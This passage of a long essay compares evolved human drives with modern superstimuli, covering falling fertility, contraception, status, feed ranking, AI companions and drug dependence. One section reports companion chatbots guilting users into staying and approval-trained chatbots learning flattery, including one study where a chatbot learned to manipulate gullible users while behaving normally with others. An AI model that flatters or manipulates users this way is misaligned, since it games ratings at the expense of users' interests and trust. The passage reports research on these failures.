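They also find that the recent fall has been concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women. This counts against a popular explanation that educated women have fewer children because they would give up better careers. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern, and conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. Yudkowsky's speculation that the market offers ever more tempting alternatives to children could be part of this, but we can't tell from falling birth rates alone whether temptation or the price of housing is responsible.

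Counting births exaggerates how far reproduction has fallen. Over most of history the world's population grew very slowly, so couples must have raised, on average, only slightly more than two children to adulthood, however many were born. A couple today with two healthy children has about as many. But many couples now could afford to raise six and choose not to. The gap between how many children people have and how many their resources allow has therefore become very wide, while the fall in the number of surviving children per couple is modest worldwide, though larger in countries where fertility is far below replacement.

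Even fertility modestly below replacement matters if it lasts. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that if the fertility rates now normal in much of the world continued, population would decline, perhaps quickly. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is about 71 percent as large as the last, and after ten generations only 3 or 4 percent of the original number remains.

Governments have struggled to raise birth rates with money. Singapore has committed nearly 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. It might have fallen further without incentives, but lack of money can't be the main reason for small families in such a rich country.

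### What contraception changed

Effective contraception almost completely separates a single act of sex from having children, but that doesn't show that contraception caused the fall in births. French birth rates began falling in the late 18th century, and those of many other European countries in the late 19th, long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Before the pill, couples limited the size of their families through withdrawal, abstinence and abortion. Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* dates forms of the condom to at least 5,000 years ago.

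Modern contraceptives made small families easier to achieve. Suppose a couple has had all the children they want and will remain fertile for another 15 years. If their method fails in one year out of five, they can expect about three more pregnancies unless they largely give up sex. If it fails in one year out of 100, the expected number is 0.15. Women can also use the pill without a man's cooperation, and young people can delay parenthood without delaying sex. Contraception thus weakened the effect of sexual desire on fertility, but not the effect of wanting children.

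Sotala points out that sex alone never produced surviving children, which implies that the desire to raise them always mattered too. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. The wish for children is still common. In a 2022 survey he mentions, 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any. So sex was one of several proxies for offspring, and technology has affected the others much less.

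Infanticide among foragers could have increased their fitness. A mother who must carry her youngest child between camps may lose both children if she tries to keep a second baby, so giving one up could leave her with more surviving children. A couple in a rich city who stop at one child don't face that danger, so the same caution about raising another child may now reduce their fitness.

### Status still attracts partners

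In many traditional societies, high-ranking men had more children than other men. Researchers had found no such link in rich countries, and some concluded that evolution could not explain modern behavior. To find where the link had broken, Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, tested separately whether status predicted how many children a representative sample of French-Canadian men had and whether it predicted how much sex they had.

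Status was unrelated to how many children men had. But Pérusse also estimated each man's *potential fertility*, the number of children he might have had given how often he had sex. Status accounted for as much as 62 percent of the differences between men on this measure (a correlation of about 0.79). Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have had considerably more children without contraception and monogamy.

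If he is right, status still brings men more sex, as it did for their ancestors, but contraception keeps that sex from producing more children, which is a good example of a proxy gap. But potential fertility is calculated from men's own reports of their sex lives, and high-status men might exaggerate more than others. The 62 percent is also the top of his range, so the link was weaker in some comparisons. His finding also doesn't separate the effect of contraception from that of monogamy, which is a custom rather than a technology.

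Later research on income suggests that the break between status and having children is less complete than Pérusse thought. Rosemary Hopcroft found that American men with higher incomes had more biological children than poorer men, while women with higher incomes had fewer. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found that richer men in Britain also had more children, mainly because poor men were more likely to have none. Measures that combine income with education can obscure this pattern, because educated people tend to start families later. Higher income may therefore still lead men to have more children, partly by making them more attractive as husbands, though it no longer produces the very large families that some past rulers had.

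The pattern for women fits a conflict between paid work and childcare better than a failed drive. A woman who earns more gives up more income when she stays home with a child. Men have usually done less of the childcare, so having children interferes less with their earning.

### Is a large population a success?

Cannell thinks arguments about condoms miss the main result, which is how successful humans have been as a species. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he estimates that humans score more than 10,000. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, we should find traces of other clever species that died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. He adds that many people do care about their lineage, as the old nobility did about bloodlines.

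One commenter objected that Cannell was counting the wrong thing. Natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. Suppose carriers of a gene have 10 percent more young than other animals, but each copy makes life slightly harder for the whole species. Starting from 1 percent of the population, the gene will reach 99 percent in about 97 generations, even if the total population shrinks throughout. A gene that helps the species but slightly harms its carriers will disappear.

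Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups. A gene that destroys its population disappears with it, and organisms have evolved defenses against genes that copy themselves at the body's expense. His critics accept that species compete, but think selection within a species is usually far stronger. They also accuse him of choosing his measure of success after seeing the result, because almost any process looks successful when judged by what it produced.

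The dispute is partly about whether to ask how humanity as a whole has fared or how individuals behave. The size of the human population is good evidence that intelligence and technology haven't been fatal to reproduction so far, but not that individuals use their opportunities to spread their genes. If everyone's family grows equally, nobody gains fitness relative to anyone else, and a person who declines to have children he could easily raise loses fitness however large the population is.

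Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, considers the usual complaint that people who cared about their genes would use modern wealth to raise families of 50. In her view, natural selection in its broadest sense favors whatever continues to exist, whether organisms, ideas or tools. By that standard humans may do extremely well, since they could one day spread to other stars, though she grants that they might also destroy themselves.

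Critics raised the same objection about relative fitness against her, since selection can favor individuals who drive their own group to extinction. A second objection is that survival helps with almost any goal. Someone who wants to compose music or explore the galaxy has to stay alive, so a long human future wouldn't show that people had inherited a goal resembling what selection favors. Her standard may also be too easy to meet, since rocks persist for billions of years without reproducing and nobody would call them a success of natural selection.

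### Is fitness a target at all?

Sotala questions whether selection has an aim that people could fail to share. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait in a given place and time, and that the favored trait keeps changing. For example, pale peppered moths were hard for birds to see in the English countryside. When factory soot darkened the trees, dark moths became more common until the air was cleaner. If a breeder picks pale moths because he likes them, pale moths have high fitness by definition, but it would be odd to say the breeder was aiming at fitness.

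Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Sotala uses the example of fruit bushes, some of which evolve trunks and shade their neighbors. While the tall plants are rare, they outcompete the bushes. Once all the plants have trunks, they shade one another and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit, so each leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

On this view, selection gave people several drives, and someone who chooses a career over a third child is still weighing those drives against each other.

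One commenter replied that the color of wild moths doesn't change at random, because birds eat the moths they can see. Both colors spread because they helped moths survive and breed. A breeder can choose any color, but in the wild, survival and reproduction explain which traits spread. It is therefore reasonable to say that selection was "for" survival and reproduction, as long as this isn't taken to mean that selection has a plan.

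The commenter also agreed with Sotala that people have kept their old drives, but was concerned that these drives now produce different results, including fewer children. Sotala accepted this weaker claim in his answer. He rejects only the stronger claim that modern people do something wholly unlike what their ancestors were selected to do. His argument therefore undermines the idea that human motives suddenly broke away from evolution, but not the idea of a proxy gap, which can open without any change in motives.

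### Will large families take over?

If some people have more children than others and their children do the same, low birth rates should eventually rise. Suppose 1 percent of a population has 4 children per woman and the rest have 1.5, with replacement at 2.1. If every child copies its parents' family size, the large-family group nearly doubles each generation while the rest of the population shrinks.

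| Generations from now | Population if all children copy their parents (today = 100) | Population if half the children of large families switch to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 53 |
| 4 | 39 | 29 |
| 7 | 100 | 13 |

If parents always pass the tendency on to their children, the group that began as 1 percent is a majority after five generations, and the population is back to its original size after seven, or roughly 200 years. In this model, the result is the same whether children inherit the tendency through genes or learn it at home.

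The result depends heavily on how many children copy their parents. The large-family group grows only if its women average more than 2.1 children who stay in the group. At 4 children per woman, it has to keep at least 53 percent of them. If half leave, the group shrinks, and the population falls to 13 percent of its original size after seven generations.

The group's own birth rate may also fall. If all its children stay but each generation has 10 percent fewer children per person than the one before, the group grows about tenfold and then begins to shrink. At its largest, it would be only about a tenth the size of the original population.

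Researchers have made both cases with more detailed models. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued that inherited differences in fertility would raise birth rates again and make world population unlikely to level off. Samuel Arenberg, Kevin Kuruc and colleagues answered that passing on fertility is not enough for long-run population growth, because the link between parents' and children's fertility may be too weak and even the more fertile groups may fall below replacement.

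Readers of Cannell's essay had a similar argument. One expected groups such as the Amish to eventually outnumber everyone else, and thought people might evolve to love having children more than they enjoy sex. Another replied that the differences between such groups are mostly cultural, so outside influence can weaken them, as it has in many countries that grew richer. The second reader also thought that if evolution could easily strengthen the wish for children, it would have done so long ago. This last point is weak, because a strong desire for sex used to produce children whether or not people wanted them. The wish for children has affected family size this much only since people learned to separate sex from having children.

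## Do feeds, games and AI companions extend the trend to social drives?

People want company, approval and standing in a group. These drives once helped them secure allies, mates and support in bad times, and only other people could satisfy them. Novels and television have long offered partial substitutes, but every reader of a novel gets the same text. Software arranges a social media feed for each user based on that user's past responses, and an AI companion replies to what its user says. Byrnes argued that cultures drift toward more direct stimulation but made a partial exception for the social instincts, and feeds and chatbots are a test of that exception.

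### A search that runs by itself

A feed runs in a loop that begins with software predicting how likely a user is to respond to each post it could show. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of response in April 2023, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video.

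The software then combines the predictions for each post into a score and ranks the posts by score. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A cousin's holiday photo has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2. An insult aimed at a rival party has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.54. The software puts the insult first, although the user is less likely to like it.

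The user then responds partly to the ranking itself. In an experiment reported in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people used a simulated Reddit feed. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds of engagement by about 40 percent. If one person in five engaged with a post at the top, about one in eight would engage with it in the lower position. Participants rarely said that rank had influenced them.

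Finally, the software uses the responses to update its predictions, and the loop repeats. An online game studio can run a slower version of the loop by giving two groups of players different versions of a level and keeping the version that brings more players back.

A loop of this kind automates the search for stronger stimuli. It favors whatever holds attention, not social content in particular, but people pay close attention to friends, enemies and rank. Milli and colleagues cite a theory by the psychologist William Brady and others that ranking algorithms amplify prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional content because humans evolved to learn from it. Posters who see what spreads may also write more of it, so the loop can change what people post as well as the order in which posts appear.

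### What holds attention and what people say they want

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking on 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Participants said they wanted tweets like the algorithm's slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that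 the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site, so it held their attention longer with tweets they valued only slightly more or, when the tweets were political, less.

However, people's stated preferences are not the same as a drive's function. When Milli and colleagues sorted the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry. It also became less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward users' opponents stayed about the same. People apparently endorse some of the content that appeals to group loyalty.

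*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap in young adults' news feeds. Feeds built from stated preferences resembled the engagement-maximizing feed less than a random feed did. They also kept about as much exposure to opposing views. The Twitter result may therefore be partly due to its small pool of about 20 tweets per person, about half of which the algorithm had picked.

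### What happens when people leave

The largest experiment on quitting social media took place before the 2020 US election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27 percent were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others were offered $25 to stay off for one week, so that everyone experienced quitting. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

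Leaving Facebook improved this measure of mood by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Leaving Facebook would move a person at the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram, 0.111 standard deviations, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

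Phone tracking helps explain why the effects were small. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer on all apps combined. Those who left Instagram had no detectable drop in total app use. The experiment mostly compared one set of apps with another. It also removed individuals while their friends stayed online. If a whole school quit together, its pupils might find more people to spend an afternoon with.

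An earlier experiment found more change offline. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), people who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reported spending more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They were also happier, and they kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended, which suggests that some had been using it more than they wanted to. But the study relied on people's own accounts of their time, and the tracking data from 2020 show a smaller shift.

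### How much harm to adolescents?

Researchers disagree most about teenagers, whose social media use now faces age limits and lawsuits. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined 153 studies that followed children over time. Social media use correlated with depression (r = 0.09), substance use (r = 0.14) and problematic internet use (r = 0.21). Video game use correlated with aggression (r = 0.16), but also with better attention and self-control (r = 0.10).

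A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences in depression between people, since that share is the square of the correlation. The psychologist Chris Ferguson made this point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* and suspects that even this weak link is inflated. In the same article, Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge took the possible harm more seriously but noted that children may turn to social media because they are unhappy, rather than the reverse. Only about a fifth of the results that Teague and colleagues combined took account of how the children were doing at the start.

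A study at the University of Manchester followed nearly 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. According to tportal's *Rušenje mita*, those who increased their time on social media or games had no later rise in anxiety or depression. In Teague and colleagues' data, the correlation between social media use and depression was much weaker in studies lasting more than a year than in shorter ones. If social media does cause depression, the effect may therefore be short-lived.

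The case for harm relies more on experiments. *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe For Teens*, published in After Babel, the newsletter founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, cites a review by Lopes and colleagues of 35 studies with 7,160 participants. Taking a break from social media for at least a week reduced symptoms of depression by 0.21 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.27. After Babel compares the effect on depression with that of school prevention programs, which is also about 0.21. Members of Haidt's research group helped write the review.

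The two sides agree more about the size of the link than their language suggests. Between two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.09 corresponds to a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so "less than 1 percent" and "0.2 standard deviations" are almost the same finding. Such a difference would be hard to notice in one teenager but could matter a great deal across millions if social media causes it.

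The experiments don't settle that. People who quit know they have quit and may expect to feel better, and most participants have been young adults rather than adolescents. The Facebook and Instagram experiment, by far the largest, found effects a fifth to a third as large as the combined estimate for depression.

A recent attempt to repeat an influential 2018 experiment found no benefit from limiting social media use. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* reports that researchers asked young adults to limit their use, generally to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Of the 346 people in the limited groups who provided later data, only 10 percent kept to the limit for even one week. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, treats the result as evidence against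 the claim that social media is harmful, and points out that the researchers registered their plans in advance, unlike those of 2018. But because the participants hardly cut back, the result can't show what cutting back does. Their failure is better evidence that social media is hard to resist, or at least that a researcher's instruction does little to make people resist it.

A trial in Bradford, England, that limits adolescents' social media use may provide better evidence. According to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, the researchers will measure time spent with friends and family as well as anxiety and sleep. They planned the main phase for autumn 2026.

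### AI companions and loneliness

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner. It is always available and never needs anything in return, which makes it a plausible superstimulus for the wish for company.

The trials so far don't show people abandoning their friends for AI companions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or to play word games for three weeks. Chatting did not significantly change people's social health or relationships overall. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 participants that made the same kind of comparison. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. However, both trials assigned people to use a companion, and people who seek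 one out may respond differently.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The research team included people from OpenAI. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

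People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one.

Companies can exploit the drive for companionship, whatever AI companions' average effect on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarizes an audit of six companion apps, five of which tried to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye. The chatbots made users feel guilty, hinted that users would miss something if they left, or wrote as though physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. A user who stays out of guilt to comfort a chatbot satisfies a drive to look after others without helping anyone.

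### Why training on approval produces flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the chatbot give more answers of that kind. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

In the data examined in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. People sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Human approval can't be the only cause of the models' flattery, because some was already present before they were trained on people's preferences.

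In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. In an experiment with simulated users, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot trained on user feedback could learn to manipulate the most gullible users, even when they made up only 2 percent of the total, while behaving normally with the rest.

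Flattery is also reward hacking, because it raises a chatbot's rating without improving the answer. It exploits users' wish for approval. A neighbor's admiration used to be informative, because the neighbor could withhold it and might later lend a hand. A chatbot can praise every user at once and won't give them that kind of practical help. Its praise also removes a limit that older kinds of status had, since not everyone in a village could be its most respected member.

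### Has the drive for status kept working?

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that the drive for status has adapted remarkably well to technology. He points out that signs of status vary enormously between cultures, yet people reliably learn to recognize them. They pursue money, military success or scientific citations through decades-long careers that no forager could have imagined.

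Tyre contrasts this with sexual attraction. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile still finds her just as attractive, because he responds to features he can see. No list of such features could define prestige, which people seek even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

He later called the post badly written and narrowed its claim. He accepts that evolution did not make people want to spread their genes. But he had heard people argue that evolution could never have done so, because it can only instill desires close to the senses, such as a taste for sugar. He thinks status shows that evolution can lead people to pursue something abstract and apply all their intelligence to it.

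Tyre himself raises the difficulty that people may simply give the name "status" to whatever parts of the old drive survived in new settings. Byrnes, in what appears to be his reply, explains the drive more simply, saying that people find it rewarding when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about them. On his account, the reward begins with people meeting in person and spreads to similar situations, such as praise online. He adds that the drive could diverge from status as people normally understand it, for example if everyone became addicted to "sycophantic digital friends".

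Other commenters objected that status now does little for reproduction. Pérusse's finding that French-Canadian men's status was unrelated to how many children they had fits this objection, although later studies found that richer men have somewhat more children. Commenters also pointed to people who seek status in video games, obscure hobbies or music fandom. One reviewer of the post answered that the drive is for human status of any kind, so a player whom other players admire has real status.

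The reviewer is right about the proxy, but that doesn't show whether it still serves its function. A top player may have admirers in 20 countries but nobody to drive him to the hospital. By contrast, a respected surgeon's reputation usually brings her income, colleagues and perhaps a partner, so her pursuit of status still serves much of its function even if she has no children.

Tyre's evidence shows that people keep pursuing status in new settings. This is compatible with a wide proxy gap and may even make it easier for one to open. A follower count would not easily satisfy someone who cared only about the respect of people in the same room, just as a gull chick that pecked only at real bills would ignore a painted rod.

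### Are friends harder to replace than food?

Many people buy diet soda because it is sweet without supplying energy, and knowing this doesn't spoil the taste. Friendship depends more on what people believe about each other. Someone who discovered that a computer program had written all of a friend's letters would probably feel that she had lost a friend, even if she had enjoyed every letter. A wish for children seems even harder to satisfy with a simulation. Many people adopt, which satisfies their wish to raise a child even though it doesn't pass on their genes, but an adopted child is a real person who benefits from their care.

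*Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study that asked 479 Dutch teenagers every day for 100 days about their well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. Heavier use of TikTok, YouTube and, to a lesser extent, Instagram was usually associated with worse outcomes, while the results for WhatsApp and Snapchat were typically neutral or positive. Teenagers use WhatsApp and Snapchat largely to talk to people they know, so these apps may do more to connect them with friends than to replace those friends.

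A British pilot study offers similar evidence. Teenagers in 309 households tried limits on social media for a month and reported better sleep, mood and concentration, according to CNA's *UK teens report sleep, wellbeing gains under social media restrictions, study shows*. But many felt cut off from their friends, especially those who mainly kept in touch through Snapchat.

If feeds were replacing friendship on a large scale, giving them up should make people less lonely, at least once they had time to see friends again. The results are mixed. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the limit made young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety less lonely. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 young adults chose to take a week's break. Their symptoms of depression fell by about 25 percent, but their loneliness didn't change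 significantly, perhaps because a week is too short to rebuild a social life.

People can also lose time with friends without accepting a substitute for them. Someone who plans to watch videos on their phone for ten minutes and watches for two hours has used up the evening without deciding that videos are as good as company. People could end up without children in the same way, if they postpone having them until it is too late, and a trial of a few weeks could not detect that.

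## What keeps most people from the extremes, and can genes catch up?

Hardly anyone eats, drinks or plays as much as technology makes possible. One reason is that most drives are self-limiting. A forager who kept eating honey after he was full would have gained little and lost time he needed to find water, so selection favored appetites that fade once an animal has had enough.

### Limits in the body and mind

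Satiety is the most familiar limit. Food stretches the stomach, the gut releases hormones that reduce appetite, and the next bite appeals less than the last. In the earlier dose example, a dose of x gives a benefit of x − x²/10, and the person always wants more. Suppose instead that each unit pleases him a little less than the one before, so that his total liking is x − x²/12. His liking peaks at a dose of 6, so he stops there and gets a benefit of 2.4, almost the best possible. Now suppose a manufacturer makes the product half as filling, but the first taste no more pleasant. His liking becomes x − x²/24 and peaks at 12, so he takes twice as much and his benefit falls to minus 2.4.

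Soft, energy-dense food can weaken satiety in this way. Variety can too, because people tire of one flavor before they tire of eating. Barbara Rolls and colleagues found in 1981 that people ate about a third more when offered sandwiches with four different fillings instead of one. A social media feed offers even more variety, since every post is different, and nothing in the body fills up as a person scrolls.

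Tolerance is a less reliable limit. When a repeated stimulus produces a weaker response, an animal may lose interest, but a person can also take more. Opioid users become tolerant to the pleasure, and many raise the dose to restore it. They also become tolerant to the drug's effect on breathing, though not always at the same rate. They lose this tolerance after some weeks without the drug, so a dose that was ordinary before a stay in prison can kill someone after release. Makers of games and videos can get around tolerance more safely by changing the content.

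Illness can limit consumption after a single bad experience. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Garcia showed that rats avoid a flavor that was followed by illness, even hours later. In a 1966 experiment with Robert Koelling, rats drank flavored water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Those that then became ill avoided the flavor but not the light and noise, while those that received electric shocks did the reverse. Rats apparently link sickness to flavor more easily than to light or noise. This protects an animal against poisonous berries, but it works only if the harm feels like sickness and comes soon. Sugar rots teeth over years and smoking causes cancer over decades, so neither harm produces this kind of aversion.

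Drives also limit each other. A hungry person stops playing a game to eat, and a tired one stops to sleep. Yudkowsky's essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* asks how a game could be so absorbing that after 57 hours a player would rather keep playing than eat or sleep. He guesses that the methods include challenges that are almost too hard, rewards at unpredictable intervals, a score that keeps rising, and the company of other players. That company also removes one reason to stop, because a player whose friends are in the game doesn't have to leave it to see them. A game can't provide sleep, which may be why the most extreme cases involve going without it.

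### How many users become dependent?

Drugs test these limits severely because they act on the brain's reward system without filling the stomach. Researchers call users dependent when they have symptoms such as loss of control over their use, a need for larger doses, or withdrawal. In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010) estimated how many users become dependent, using a national survey of American adults that included 28,907 people who had drunk alcohol and 2,259 who had taken cocaine. Drug Policy Facts reproduces the passage with their ten-year estimates.

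| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life | Time until half of the cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 years |

Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become dependent, but most people who try nicotine do. In the first ten years after trying the drug, nicotine users are only slightly more likely than cocaine users to become dependent. After that, few cocaine users become dependent, but nicotine users keep becoming dependent for decades. A likely reason is that cigarettes are legal, sold everywhere and don't stop people from working a full day, so people keep using them long enough to become dependent. Nicotine gives a much milder high than cocaine, so the strength of a drug's reward is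 a poor guide to how many of its users become dependent.

Heroin users are more likely than cocaine users to become dependent, and they do so faster. Michigan State University's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018) reports that Olga Santiago Rivera, James Anthony and colleagues, using data from 2002 to 2016, found that about 30 percent of people who started using heroin were dependent within 12 months. A passage from their paper, quoted on Drug Policy Facts, gives a plausible range of 23 to 38 percent. It also combines three older surveys in which about 26 percent of people who had ever used heroin had been dependent on it.

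The share who become dependent within a year can't really be larger than the share who ever do. The two ranges overlap, so chance could explain the difference. Household surveys also miss many people who have died, gone to prison or lost their homes. Heroin users who became dependent are more likely to be among them, so the lifetime figure is probably too low.

Newer estimates for cannabis are higher than the 8.9 percent in the table. *What is the prevalence and risk of cannabis use disorders* (2020) combined 21 studies and found that 13 percent of cannabis users were dependent and 22 percent had a cannabis use disorder, a broader category. Among young people who used it weekly or daily, the risk of dependence rose to 33 percent. Using cannabis medicinally doesn't seem to offer much protection. Dawson, Stjepanovic and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The prevalence of cannabis use disorders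 in people who use medicinal cannabis* that 25 percent of medicinal users had a disorder. For stimulants, *Characterizing Pathways of Non-oral Prescription Stimulant Non-medical Use Among Adults* cites figures of 16.7 percent of people who have ever used cocaine and 11.2 percent of those who have ever used amphetamines.

All these percentages depend on whom researchers count as users. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) notes that this research usually relies on the memories of everyone who has ever used a drug. Including people who smoked cannabis once at a party lowers the percentage without showing whether regular users can stop. Worldwide estimates are also uncertain. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders* gives 39.5 million people with drug use disorders among 296 million users in 2021, or 13 percent. Political Economist's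 *World Drug Report 2024* gives 64 million among 292 million in 2022, or 22 percent. Users can't have changed that much in a year, so the difference must come from the estimation methods.

The percentages also leave out people who never try a drug. If 2 percent of a population try heroin and 26 percent of them become dependent, about one person in 200 becomes dependent. People who try heroin are not typical, so if everyone else tried it too, their rate of dependence could be higher or lower than 26 percent.

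### Soldiers who stopped using heroin

In 1971, two congressmen returned from Vietnam claiming that 10 to 15 percent of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, describe how President Nixon's drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, then arranged for the military to test every soldier's urine before he went home. Anyone who tested positive had to stay two more weeks to detoxify but faced no other punishment. Jaffe also commissioned Lee Robins, who had studied drug use among young Americans, to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

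Robins and her colleagues drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971 and another 450 from those who had tested positive. They interviewed 95 percent of the men 8 to 12 months later and tested urine from 92 percent to check their answers.

In the random sample, 34 percent of the men had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 percent had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. After returning, 10 percent used heroin, and just under 1 percent became addicted again. Some accounts give the rate of addiction after return as 5 percent. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, for example, says that 5 percent of those who had been addicted remained so in the first year. This agrees with the lower figure, because 5 percent of the 20 percent who had been addicted is 1 percent of all the men. Robins's team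 followed up a smaller group three years after their return and found that 2 percent were addicted and 5 percent had been at some point since coming home.

Many people at first refused to believe the results. In American studies, more than 90 percent of heroin addicts who had received treatment were using again within a year. But most of those patients had injected heroin, while most users in Vietnam smoked it and only 9 percent mainly injected it. The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed about as often as other American patients.

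Almost all of the men's circumstances changed when they went home. In Vietnam, heroin was about 90 percent pure and a day's supply cost $6. In the United States, a $20 bag was only about 10 percent pure, which made injecting the most efficient way to use it. Most veterans said heroin was still easy to get where they lived. They said they stayed away from it mainly because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their friends and family strongly disapproved.

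Drinking changed in the opposite direction. Many soldiers were under 21, and the army allowed enlisted men only beer. The share who drank heavily fell from about one in four before Vietnam to one in six there. Three years after they returned, more than a third had serious problems with alcohol, and these problems were especially common among those who had used heroin. Some men may have replaced one drug with another that was cheaper and more acceptable at home. They also continued to use cannabis, which was easy to get and which their friends minded less.

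The study is strong evidence that heroin addiction depends on more than the drug. It is much weaker evidence for willpower, because once home the men didn't have to resist cheap, smokable heroin in the company of other users. It also doesn't show that circumstances alone explain the men's behavior. A man who stays away from heroin because his wife would leave him is exercising self-control, but he has a reason he lacked in Vietnam. Even in Vietnam, most heroin users did not take it every day.

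Trials that pay people not to take drugs support the same conclusion. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes a 1991 trial in which Stephen Higgins and his colleagues offered cocaine users education about the drug and cash for abstaining. These users abstained for significantly longer than people in a 12-step program. Someone with no control over his cocaine use would not respond to money. But the users presumably already had good reasons to stop, including their health, and those had not been enough. This suggests that a small immediate reward can help even when a large but distant one doesn't.

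People can also stop without such a big change of surroundings, though it may take many years. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed Australians with heroin dependence for 18 to 20 years. The share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7 percent to 24.4 percent, with almost all of the decline in the first 11 years. The true decline may be smaller if the people researchers lost track of were doing worse.

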